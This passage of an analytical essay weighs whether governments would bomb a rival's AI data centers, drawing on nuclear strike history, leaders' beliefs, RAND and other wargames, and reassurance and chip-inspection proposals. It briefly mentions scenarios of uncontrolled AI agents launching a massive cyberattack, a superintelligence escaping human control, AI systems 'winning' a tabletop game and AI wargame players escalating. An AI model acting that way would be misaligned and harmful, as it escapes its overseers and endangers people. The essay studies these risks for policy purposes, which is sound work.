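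Israel also tried to make retaliation less likely by saying nothing publicly about the raid, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to respond. Syria bulldozed the remains of the reactor. Israeli leaders apparently relied on Assad being unwilling to start a war he would lose, rather than on Syria being unable to fire missiles. The case is therefore better evidence for the role of perceived resolve than for the role of perceived ability to retaliate.

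### Weak targets that nobody attacked

Weakness alone does not invite attack, or there would have been many more raids. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons, and it had poor relations with Israel, which was far stronger. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly, in Fuhrmann's view, because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa, which could not have retaliated against Soviet territory. The Soviet Union considered a strike and asked the United States to help. The United States did not respond positively, and no strike followed.

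These cases rule out the simple claim that leaders attack because they can do so safely. They are weaker evidence against the claim that safety makes an attack more likely, other things being equal, because other factors discouraged an attack. Israel had little motive to attack Algeria, and the Soviet Union would have had to operate thousands of miles from home.

Bush's decision not to bomb Syria's reactor is harder to explain away. He did not want Syria to have the bomb, and his air force could easily have destroyed the reactor. He did not give military retaliation as a reason for refusing. Political consequences and doubts about the threat were enough to stop him, and he would probably have refused even if Syria had been weaker.

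### Iran in 2025 and 2026

For years, the standard case against bombing Iran was that success was doubtful and retaliation could be severe. During Barack Obama's presidency, Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy and warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz. Iran could also call on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, which had many rockets within range of Israel.

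Much of this deterrent was gone when Israel attacked on June 13, 2025. During 2024, Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leaders and damaged Iran's air defenses, and Iran had fired two large missile barrages at Israel without doing much harm. Rebels had overthrown Iran's ally Assad that December. Israel had been threatening to use force for well over a decade, and it did so after Iran had become visibly weaker. Of the nuclear cases, this one fits the claim best.

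The threat was also growing. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the attack. Israel could also hope for American help against Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain that only the largest American bombs had much chance of damaging. All of this favored an attack, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how much Iran's weakness mattered.

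The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and nobody there was killed. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel during the twelve-day war. People who had predicted a regional war could reasonably conclude that they had overestimated Iran.

That conclusion may have encouraged the far larger attack that killed Iran's supreme leader in February 2026. If so, the experience of 2025 was misleading, because this time the war did close the Strait of Hormuz, as Fuhrmann had feared. A government may hold back after a limited strike to avoid a bigger war, but it has much less reason to hold back once its enemies start killing its leaders. The 2026 attack was also closer to preventive war than to a limited strike on a nuclear program.

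### Whether the strikes worked

President Trump said that the June 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

Much of the disagreement was about what had survived. Satellites could photograph the damaged buildings, but inspectors lost access to the main sites and could not verify what had happened to the 440 kilograms of uranium, which a few trucks could have carried. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later, which suggests they did not think the first campaign had been enough.

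Scholars still disagree about the effects of the Osirak raid. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) disputes that the raid kept Iraq from getting the bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing any misuse. In *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), Richard Betts argues that the attack may even have accelerated Iraq's nuclear program.

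Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq had been exploring its nuclear options before the raid but had no dedicated weapons program. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret, but it also forced his scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

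Whether Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor made Israel safer depends on what Saddam would have done without it. The raid may have delayed him by years if he would have sought a bomb anyway, but it helped create the danger Israel wanted to remove if he would have kept putting off the decision. The Gulf War supports the argument that the raid drove the program into secrecy. American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants in 1991, but others escaped, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

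If a rival starts a hidden program after an attack, the attack averts less harm, which lowers S in the strike rule, and a second attack is less likely to work. A leader who expects this has less reason to strike even a helpless rival. Bombing a company's data centers could have a similar effect if its government then took over the research and continued it in secret.

### Why the nuclear cases cannot settle the question

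Before 2025, Israel carried out the only two surprise raids of this kind outside a war, each on a single reactor that was not yet operating. The pattern may therefore reflect Israel's history and unusual fear of destruction as much as anything general about preventive strikes. Adding the two attacks on Iran does not remove this problem, because Israel took part in both.

The programs that states attack are not a random sample either. A government that expects a raid may never start a weapons program, or may build underground, as Iran did at Fordow. A government that can retaliate strongly may build in the open, and its rivals may never discuss an attack seriously enough to leave a record. The cases where fear of retaliation deters attacks most effectively may therefore be missing from the evidence.

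No state has attacked to stop the weapons program of a country that could reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Governments have considered preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states, though the political scientist Kenneth Waltz found such strikes hard to imagine even on states that only might have nuclear weapons. During border fighting in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann says that Moscow seriously considered a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant the threat.

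China's arsenal in 1969 was small and far from secure, yet the Soviet Union did not attack. This might mean even a few vulnerable weapons can deter, but Soviet leaders also had to consider a long war against an enormous Chinese army and the possibility that Washington would side with China. The case is weak evidence of how the United States or China would behave today, because China lacked a secure second strike then.

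### How AI differs

Most governments that considered bombing a nuclear program wanted to stop the other side from getting the bomb. They had to attack early, because a finished weapon would give the target a nuclear deterrent. The United States and China already have nuclear deterrents. Bombing a Chinese data center before a training run ended might keep China from gaining a powerful model, but China could respond with nuclear weapons however early the attack came.

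The factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified nevertheless suggest that the United States is more likely to attack China than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is autocratic. According to Fuhrmann, every nonnuclear state whose nuclear program was attacked was undemocratic. This is weak evidence about AI, however, because the fear of nuclear retaliation could easily outweigh the effect of regime type.

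A RAND typology of preventive responses to AI also draws on the history of proliferation and power shifts to identify what would influence leaders' decisions. It considers both a state whose rival is about to reach AGI and a state that has AGI and faces challengers. The nuclear record has one example of a state with a monopoly deciding whether to attack a challenger, but none of a weaker nuclear power attacking a stronger one to prevent a monopoly, as China would be doing if it struck American data centers.

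Private companies own most American AI data centers and use the same chips to serve customers and do research. Civilian status did not reliably protect nuclear sites. Osirak, a reactor France supplied for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards, and Bushehr, a power plant, were both attacked. But these were state projects with few outside users, while an attack on a large data center could interrupt services in many countries and harm investors in the attacking country.

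A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power plants special protection because damaging them could release radiation, whereas data centers have only the general protection given to civilian property. A leader might therefore expect less condemnation for bombing a data center than for bombing a reactor, particularly if few people died.

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, so a state that learned its rival had enough uranium for a bomb would know roughly what the rival could build. AI has no such material to track, which makes it harder to find the threshold for attack that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says is missing.

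AGI might also spread more easily than nuclear weapons, because software can be downloaded, unlike the Osirak reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Kreps and colleagues consider whether AGI will mainly upset the nuclear balance or give many more people destructive capabilities. If it mostly spreads those capabilities, bombing one country's data centers would accomplish little, because the danger would no longer come from a single rival.

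## How leaders form beliefs about a rival's AI and its weakness

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had many of the same advisers and much the same intelligence, and China could not strike American cities during either presidency. Kennedy looked for ways to stop the Chinese bomb, while Johnson decided to accept it. A government's decision whether to strike a rival's AI training compute would depend just as much on its leaders' beliefs, and they would know far less about the target.

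### Two presidents and one Chinese program

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues in her leader-focused theory of counter-proliferation that leaders bring their most important beliefs about nuclear weapons with them into office. She compared Kennedy and Johnson in *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017) and extended the argument to other American presidents and to Israeli prime ministers in *All Options on the Table* (2021). In her account, the beliefs that matter most are how dangerous a leader thinks the spread of nuclear weapons is and how well he thinks his country can deter the states that acquire them. A leader who is pessimistic about both is the most likely to favor preventive force.

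Whitlark looks for these beliefs in what politicians said before they took office, which reduces the risk of inferring a belief from the decision it is supposed to explain. Kennedy's record fits her theory well. In a televised debate in October 1960, he warned that as many as 20 countries, including China, might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Whitlark finds that Johnson was less alarmed about proliferation and more confident in deterrence.

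The comparison doesn't show whether Kennedy would have attacked. He died eleven months before the Chinese test, and Johnson decided after Moscow had refused to help and shortly before an election. Johnson's views may also have been less settled than the theory implies. After the test, he appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, which called for a much stronger policy against proliferation.

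China's weakness was about the same under both presidents, so it cannot explain why they differed. They disagreed about how much harm a Chinese bomb would do (S in the strike rule).

Few leaders have taken office with a settled view of superintelligence, so Whitlark's method is harder to apply to AI. Public statements are also an uncertain guide to what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but also note that his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The slogan implies that he would take great risks to stop a Chinese breakthrough, while the chip sales suggest that he is less worried, or that he cares more about other things.

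### Errors that provoke a strike and errors that prevent one

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information to what they already believe. He did not think this was necessarily irrational, since nobody can interpret an ambiguous report without some idea of what to expect. But two governments can read the same report and each become surer of its own view.

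Jervis found that leaders tend to see a rival's behavior as more planned and coordinated than it is. American companies buying chips to compete with each other could look like one national program to a Chinese official. Leaders also tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so if a rival takes precautions against them, they may conclude that it is hostile when it is only afraid.

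Overestimating a rival's strength can either prevent or provoke an attack. In 1938 British leaders greatly overestimated the damage German bombers could do to London, which gave them another reason not to fight over Czechoslovakia. Overestimating how strong a rival will become encourages an attack, because it makes waiting look more dangerous. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis observed that leaders who are too optimistic about fighting are often too pessimistic about diplomacy. A leader who makes both mistakes will think a preventive strike is safer and more necessary than it is.

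| Leader's mistake | Effect on the chance of a strike |
|---|---|
| Takes commercial data centers for a state project to dominate rivals | Raises it |
| Dismisses superintelligence as science fiction | Lowers it |
| Thinks the rival is closer to superintelligence than it is | Raises it, unless he decides it is too late to act |
| Thinks the rival is further away than it is | Lowers it for now, but leaves less time to decide later |
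| Underestimates the rival's ability or will to retaliate | Raises it |
| Doesn't know that the rival has already broken into his own AI laboratories | Raises it |
| Believes a false claim that the rival has hidden backups | Lowers it |

Small errors can change a decision if they all favor the same choice. Suppose a rival's project has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a strike has a 40% chance of working, and success would avert a harm of 40. The strike would cause direct losses of 2 and have a 35% chance of provoking a reprisal that would cause losses of 30. The expected benefit is 8 and the expected loss is 12.5, so the leader should not strike.

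Now suppose the leader gets each probability wrong by ten points, putting the danger at 60%, the chance of success at 50% and the chance of retaliation at 25%. He then expects a gain of 12 and a loss of 9.5, so he strikes. No single error would have changed his decision. The numbers are invented, but a leader who distrusts the rival and is very confident in his own air force could easily make all three errors.

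### What leaders can learn about a rival's AI

A lack of evidence can also strengthen a belief. American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had active programs for weapons of mass destruction. According to Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), analysts found this so plausible that they took the shortage of direct evidence as a sign of good concealment. But missing information sometimes does indicate a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

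An AI company that stops publishing its methods may be hiding an intelligence explosion, or it may just be keeping the methods from competitors. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence, partly because the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race seem to them to be missing. If companies became more secretive for commercial reasons, foreign governments would lose this evidence against a race even if the research had not changed.

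Leaders also get much of their information from people with a stake in what those leaders conclude. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race comes from the technology industry. They compare this to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to benefit from competitive policies. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But the companies know the most about their own models, so a leader who dismissed every warning from the industry might miss a real danger.

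Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence because they cannot imagine it. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is a good argument against ignoring superintelligence, but it doesn't help a leader decide how much risk of war to accept in order to prevent it.

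Leaders rely on different sources to judge a rival's weakness, mainly their own armed forces and intelligence services, which may tell them what they want to hear. In February 2022 Russian leaders apparently expected Ukraine to collapse within days, although their agencies had watched the country for years. A rival's ability to sabotage AI projects would be even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Its leaders might then think their AI program was safe from reprisal because the intruder had hidden the attack so well.

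AI might help leaders avoid some of these mistakes. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that AGI would be less subject to the emotions and cognitive limits that distort human judgment. But they fear that officials will rely too much on systems that have learned human biases and that an adversary can manipulate. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a related concern about defense planners who depend on recommendations they can't inspect. If an AI system reported that it had found 97% of an enemy's missile launchers, the president would have little experience to check that figure against.

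### Complacency and late alarm

Rendall and colleagues argue that officials' tendency to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may reduce the risk of preventive war, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to bomb a data center to prevent it. The drawback is that this tendency also makes officials underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that in 2025 only a handful of people in the US government understood what was happening in AI. It adds that almost nobody took the companies seriously when they said they intended to build superintelligence. The group wants officials to learn about AI early so that they don't leave the future to the heads of AI laboratories.

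Ignorant leaders may also overreact once they notice the danger. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that national security leaders rarely choose their own priorities. The September 11 attacks, for example, reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Leaders who first took superintelligence seriously when a rival seemed about to build it might have only days or weeks to respond. They would have had no time to check the intelligence reports or look for alternatives to force.

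Whether complacency lowers the overall risk depends on how dangerous that late crisis would be. Suppose a well-informed government has a 1% chance of ordering a strike in each of five years, or about 4.9% in total. An ignorant government has no chance of ordering one for four years, then panics in the fifth. Ignorance is safer unless the risk in the fifth year exceeds 4.9%, almost five times the informed government's risk for that year. A risk that high seems quite possible during a visible intelligence explosion. If AI progresses gradually, the panic may never happen, and the case for complacency is stronger.

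Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. If Burdette and Demelash are right, convincing a leader of AI's power may make a preventive attack more likely. Clark says most people would immediately answer that leaders should know the truth, but he does not think this fully resolves the dilemma.

Advisers probably can't keep leaders from learning how capable AI is, because AI companies advertise what their models can do. They have more control over which danger they emphasize. A leader who hears that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world has a reason to win the race or stop his rival. If he hears that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, he also has a reason to worry about his own country's project.

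Listeners could take some warnings about AI as arguments for caution or for a race. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, warns that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control, and then calls for complete American mobilization to "protect, promote, and prepare".

Fear of losing control of AI could also lead to a strike. A government that expected any superintelligence to kill everyone might accept enormous risks to stop a foreign project, even if it had given up its own project.

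### What players did in simulated crises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises offer some evidence about how people reason when they have to recommend a response to a crisis. Each exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 participants, chosen for their careers and knowledge, usually play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The participants learn about the crisis in two stages and recommend a response at each.

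Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. All participants received the same reports but had to decide for themselves how believable China's schedule and the company's claim were. They also debated how China would threaten American security if it reached AGI first.

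Participants who expected a first-mover advantage favored an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures, which gives some support to the worry about late alarm. Agencies normally use those procedures to question each other's evidence, and a government in a hurry would lose that check.

Participants' advice also depended on the kind of danger they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This suggests that teaching leaders about AI need not make them more aggressive if they also learn about the dangers it poses to everyone. But nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise didn't test whether China would agree.

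In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government struggles to work out who is responsible. About a week later in game time, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Predd and colleagues ran this scenario four times and found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A real government that mistakenly blamed China might attack Chinese data centers in response.

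Participants also thought the United States lacked a plan for such a crisis and the ability to analyze the AI quickly. Much of the necessary information would come from the private owners of the affected networks. Girven compares the RAND exercises to feedback in a control system. The exercises can expose gaps in a plan, but the feedback comes from what designers and players think would happen, so it cannot correct an assumption they all share.

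Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, has participants play rival governments and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu trying to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became more structured the following year. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games reported that AI races were destabilizing and that unexpected crises could change their course dramatically. Players often made international agreements, but these did not always hold. These impressions are useful for finding recurring problems but are a poor basis for estimating how often a government would attack.

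Some game results come from the moderator. In a game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator may have been right, but the result shows only what one person expected Beijing to do.

A player in another tabletop exercise described a game in which China's leaders considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AI systems won easily. In an earlier game, the American government was the worried one, and the humans won because it led a successful international pause. The player noted that China had much less leverage than the United States. A government with deep fears and little leverage might be more tempted to use force, though two games are very little evidence of how likely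 that is.

### What games can show about real leaders

War on the Rocks, an online defense publication, advises analysts to study how and why players made their choices as well as what they chose, especially when a wargame is run only once or twice. Designers can ask afterwards which intelligence a player ignored, or whether being in a team made the players more aggressive. Two Moonshots is useful in this way because it shows how participants got from a belief about first-mover advantage to an aggressive recommendation, though it doesn't show how often a president would follow the same reasoning.

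Players in an exercise about AGI don't risk their careers or their cities, so they may be bolder than real leaders. They also have two hours instead of weeks, and many know more about AI than a typical head of government. The most relevant difference may be that players learn from the invitation that AGI is important, so the exercise can't show what leaders would do if they had never taken AGI seriously, which is the situation Rendall and colleagues describe.

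Neither Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, nor Robot Insurgency was designed to test whether perceived vulnerability makes a strike more likely. Researchers could test this by giving half the groups a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal and the other half a rival without one, while keeping everything else the same. If 30% of groups chose to strike the secure rival and 50% chose to strike the vulnerable one, researchers would need about 190 groups in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

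AI players would make it much cheaper to run hundreds of wargames. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act as two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. But they concede that we don't know why AI players escalate. Until researchers find out, even hundreds of these games will be weak evidence about human leaders.

### The CNAS proposal and the Chinese reaction

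In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, proposed an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project. In *Superpowers and AGI*, his study for CNAS, he assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He considers the choices facing the United States and China across several phases, from when both are pursuing AGI to when both have it. He warns that these phases might blur together if nobody can clearly observe when AGI emerges.

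Participants in the exercise would work out when and how Washington might act. The study's executive summary does not specify military force or recommend a strike. Stokes also advises the government to track progress toward AGI, open diplomatic channels with China, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but may never be as central to AI work in China as it is in Silicon Valley. If so, the exercise would prepare American officials to stop a project that China might never fully commit to.

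Stokes was more explicit at an online event about the study. According to press coverage, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The coverage listed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers among these measures. He was asking the government to prepare for a decision, though, and the agencies might conclude they could never get good enough intelligence to justify a strike.

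An editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the study "highly inflammatory" and said it openly discussed military strikes on data centers and even raised the idea of a "preemptive strike". Two paragraphs after saying that the study discussed strikes, the editorial referred to what it means to "advocate" them. It also called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism.

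Global Times treats the study as a clue to official American thinking. It points out that Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS, later became the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, and that Stokes had also worked in the White House. Jervis's work suggests that governments easily see more coordination in such connections than there is. The inference still has some basis, because people in Washington do move between think tanks and government, and their ideas sometimes become policy.

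The editorial is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. It notes that both countries are nuclear powers and says that the implications of a strike need "no elaboration". This was probably meant to deter Americans as well as inform Chinese readers, and a government trying to deter an attack has reason to sound certain that it would retaliate.

Chinese military planners probably already assumed that their American counterparts had considered attacking data centers, since armed forces plan for many wars they never fight. News of an exercise might therefore change their view of AGI more than their view of American intentions. Chinese skeptics of superintelligence might decide they had underestimated the technology if they learned that the United States was considering war to stop a Chinese AGI project.

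China might then spend more on AGI, protect its data centers and publish less of its research. American officials could take this as evidence that China was racing for dominance, even if China was responding to American planning.

The exercise might instead discourage a Chinese project, as supporters of MAIM would hope. But for that to work, Chinese leaders would need to know what to avoid, and an exercise to find out when the United States should intervene would suggest that Washington had not decided. The exercise might also make American officials less willing to strike. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs learned through detailed planning how many flights an attack on China's nuclear program would require. A similar discovery about data centers would not reassure Beijing if Chinese officials knew about the exercise but not its conclusions.

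## Whether reassurance and agreements can lower the risk

Reassurance makes a strike look less necessary by lowering a leader's estimate of h, the probability that a rival's project is dangerous. Deterrence instead raises the harm the leader expects to suffer in return. In the earlier example, a leader who expected no retaliation would attack once h passed 10%, while one who saw a 30% chance of a limited reprisal would attack only if h passed 55%.

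Suppose talks or inspections lower both leaders' estimates from 60% to 40%. The leader who fears retaliation calls off the strike, but the other still attacks. A state that looks unable to retaliate therefore has to reassure its rivals much more than a state that looks dangerous to attack.

### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean the United States using overwhelming AI power to undermine another country's survival, which is what a threatened government fears most. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States decides not to pose this threat, even if its AI would make trampling easy. It doesn't have to stop developing AI or give up its lead. Patell and Guest defend restraint as a way to protect Americans from a preventive war, and note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

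American restraint could prevent an attack even if China does not fully trust it. A Chinese leader who fears trampling has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use it against China. Suppose he would attack if he put the overall risk above 40%, and he gives each belief an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. He then puts the overall risk at 51% and attacks. If American policy lowers only the last estimate, to 60%, the overall risk falls to 38% and he does not attack. If he were certain of the first two beliefs, the last estimate would have to fall to 40% or lower to prevent an attack.

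A promise by a future dominant power is hard to believe for two reasons. First, it faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, because it has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when penalties that look large today might seem trivial. Second, intentions change. China would have to trust presidents whom Americans have not yet elected, and even presidents who made the promise sincerely might think differently once they could dominate everyone.

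Patell and Guest model such promises as a game in which a state that breaks its promise gains V and suffers a penalty m. An aggressive state keeps its promise only if m is at least as large as V. If domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and the penalty to its reputation would be 10, China should expect it to break its promise. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend it too. It has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained government does.

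Their options range from ordinary diplomacy to technology that does not exist yet:

| Measure | Why it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Regular contact gives some evidence of American aims | Talk is cheap, so an aggressive state would say the same |
| AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | They might refuse to help with an attack | Training is unreliable, and the owner can retrain the system |
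| More congressional control over first strikes | A president who broke the promise would pay a higher political price | A fast or covert attack could escape the rules |
| American AI chips held in another country | The United States would lose the chips if it broke its promise | The loss might be too small to matter, or the United States might take the chips back |
| Weapons that work only after an enemy attack | The United States could not use them to start a war | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
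| Automatic locking of American military assets after an American first strike | Punishment would not depend on anyone's courage | A false alarm could be disastrous |

They favor combining two or more of the first three options and treat the rest as speculative. Even the congressional option has gaps. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike could end much sooner.

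The chip proposal is the most interesting because it would deliberately make the United States vulnerable. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them. This conflicts with current policy. In November 2026, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

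A promise that covered only the American armed forces would also leave out much of what China fears. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power. If Chinese officials see companies' AI systems the same way, Washington has to reassure them about privately owned systems too.

Reassurance and agreements are most promising when a rival's leaders are worried but unsure. They are weakest with the leaders most likely to attack, who are convinced that hostile American dominance is close.

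### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM, called Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI projects, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this last part, resilience, the most important.

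The pledge not to attack does not solve the commitment problem. A government considering a preventive strike fears what its rival will do later. Its own promise does not reduce that fear, and the government would break the promise if the fear became strong enough. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and suggests that the United States also show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. This would give China some evidence of American intentions, though a state that hoped to dominate later would have good reason to behave well until then.

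Resilience can help even if Chinese leaders don't believe American promises, because it reduces the shift in power they expect. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, attacking was worthwhile only if the shift exceeded 25 percentage points. If Chinese leaders expected a shift of 30 points and better defenses reduced that to 20, they would no longer have a reason to attack.

But those defenses would have to be China's own, because hardening American data centers makes a Chinese strike less likely to succeed without protecting China from American AI. To reduce China's motive to strike, the United States would have to tolerate, or even welcome, Chinese preparations that made American AI less useful against China, which few American officials would find easy to support.

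Whether resilience solves the problem also depends on how gradually AI advances. Mazarr expects gradual progress, and he says most reports find that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. If they are right, the shift may never become large enough to justify a war. He concedes that this could change if one side seemed about to cross a single profound threshold. In that case his proposal would only ease the problem, since defenses built for gradual change might not be ready.

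His measures also conflict with each other. Hiding and dispersing AI sites would make them harder to attack, but also harder for a rival to check for alarming activity. Fortified but visible sites would avoid some of this conflict. The missile silos limited by Cold War arms treaties were similarly hard to destroy but easy for satellites to count.

### What inspectors and attackers could learn

To reassure a rival about its AI, a state has to show that its known systems are not a threat and that it has no secret ones. Patell and Guest consider both very difficult. Tests of what a model can do are still immature, developers want to keep their methods secret, and an owner can cheaply retrain a model after it passes. Ruling out secret systems is more practical, because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

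*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how governments could track these chips. They would follow new chips from the few companies that make them, and look for existing ones using company reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors at each site would then check whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. This would probably require physical access at first, though tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips might later replace some inspections.

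Under the proposal, training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

If an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use for training a large model. A data center with 100,000 of the chips would pass the upper limit in less than six hours and do a hundred times as much in about 23 days. If its owner expelled the inspectors, other governments would have little time to respond. But they would know roughly how much time they had, so they would have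 less reason to strike early because they were unsure.

The same information could help an attacker, since a complete list of AI sites, with the number of chips at each, is also a list of targets. It would reveal little about the largest data centers, which are visible from space, but it could expose the many smaller ones that hold much of the world's AI compute. The danger has a precedent in Iraq, where, according to press reports in 1999, American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

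The table shows how inspections could change a leader's decision. A successful strike would avert a harm of 40, and the direct costs of striking and the expected retaliation total 5.

| Situation | Chance the project is dangerous | Chance a strike works | Expected benefit | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 50% | 30% | 6 | Yes |
| Inspectors find nothing | 20% | 50% | 4 | No |
| Inspectors find a violation | 90% | 50% | 18 | Yes |
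| The owner later expels the inspectors | 50% | 50% | 10 | Yes |

With these invented numbers, inspections protect a harmless project even though they make it easier to destroy. If the inspections end, the attacker becomes as afraid of the project as before but still knows where the chips are, so expelling inspectors is more dangerous than never having admitted them.

Good inspection rules could limit how much a state has to expose. Inspectors need to know how many chips a company has and what the chips are being used for, but not where the company stores backup copies of its models. They also learn nothing about missile submarines by inspecting data centers. A state that is confident in its nuclear deterrent can therefore open its AI sites at less risk than a state that already feels vulnerable. As a result, the governments that most need to reassure their rivals may be the least willing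 to accept inspections.

### A ban backed by force

Scher and colleagues want this monitoring to support a worldwide halt on developing superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably serve human interests, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries agreed to stop but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

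The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. It would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms could otherwise make the limits on training useless. It would pressure violators with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and the draft agreement permits force as a last resort. The researchers accept that the United States would lose its lead and that sensitive information might leak. They also say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

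Such a ban deals with the commitment problem more directly than a promise of restraint, because neither side would gain the power it would otherwise have to promise not to abuse. Each would only need to check that the other had not resumed work, and could do so while both were still about as strong as before.

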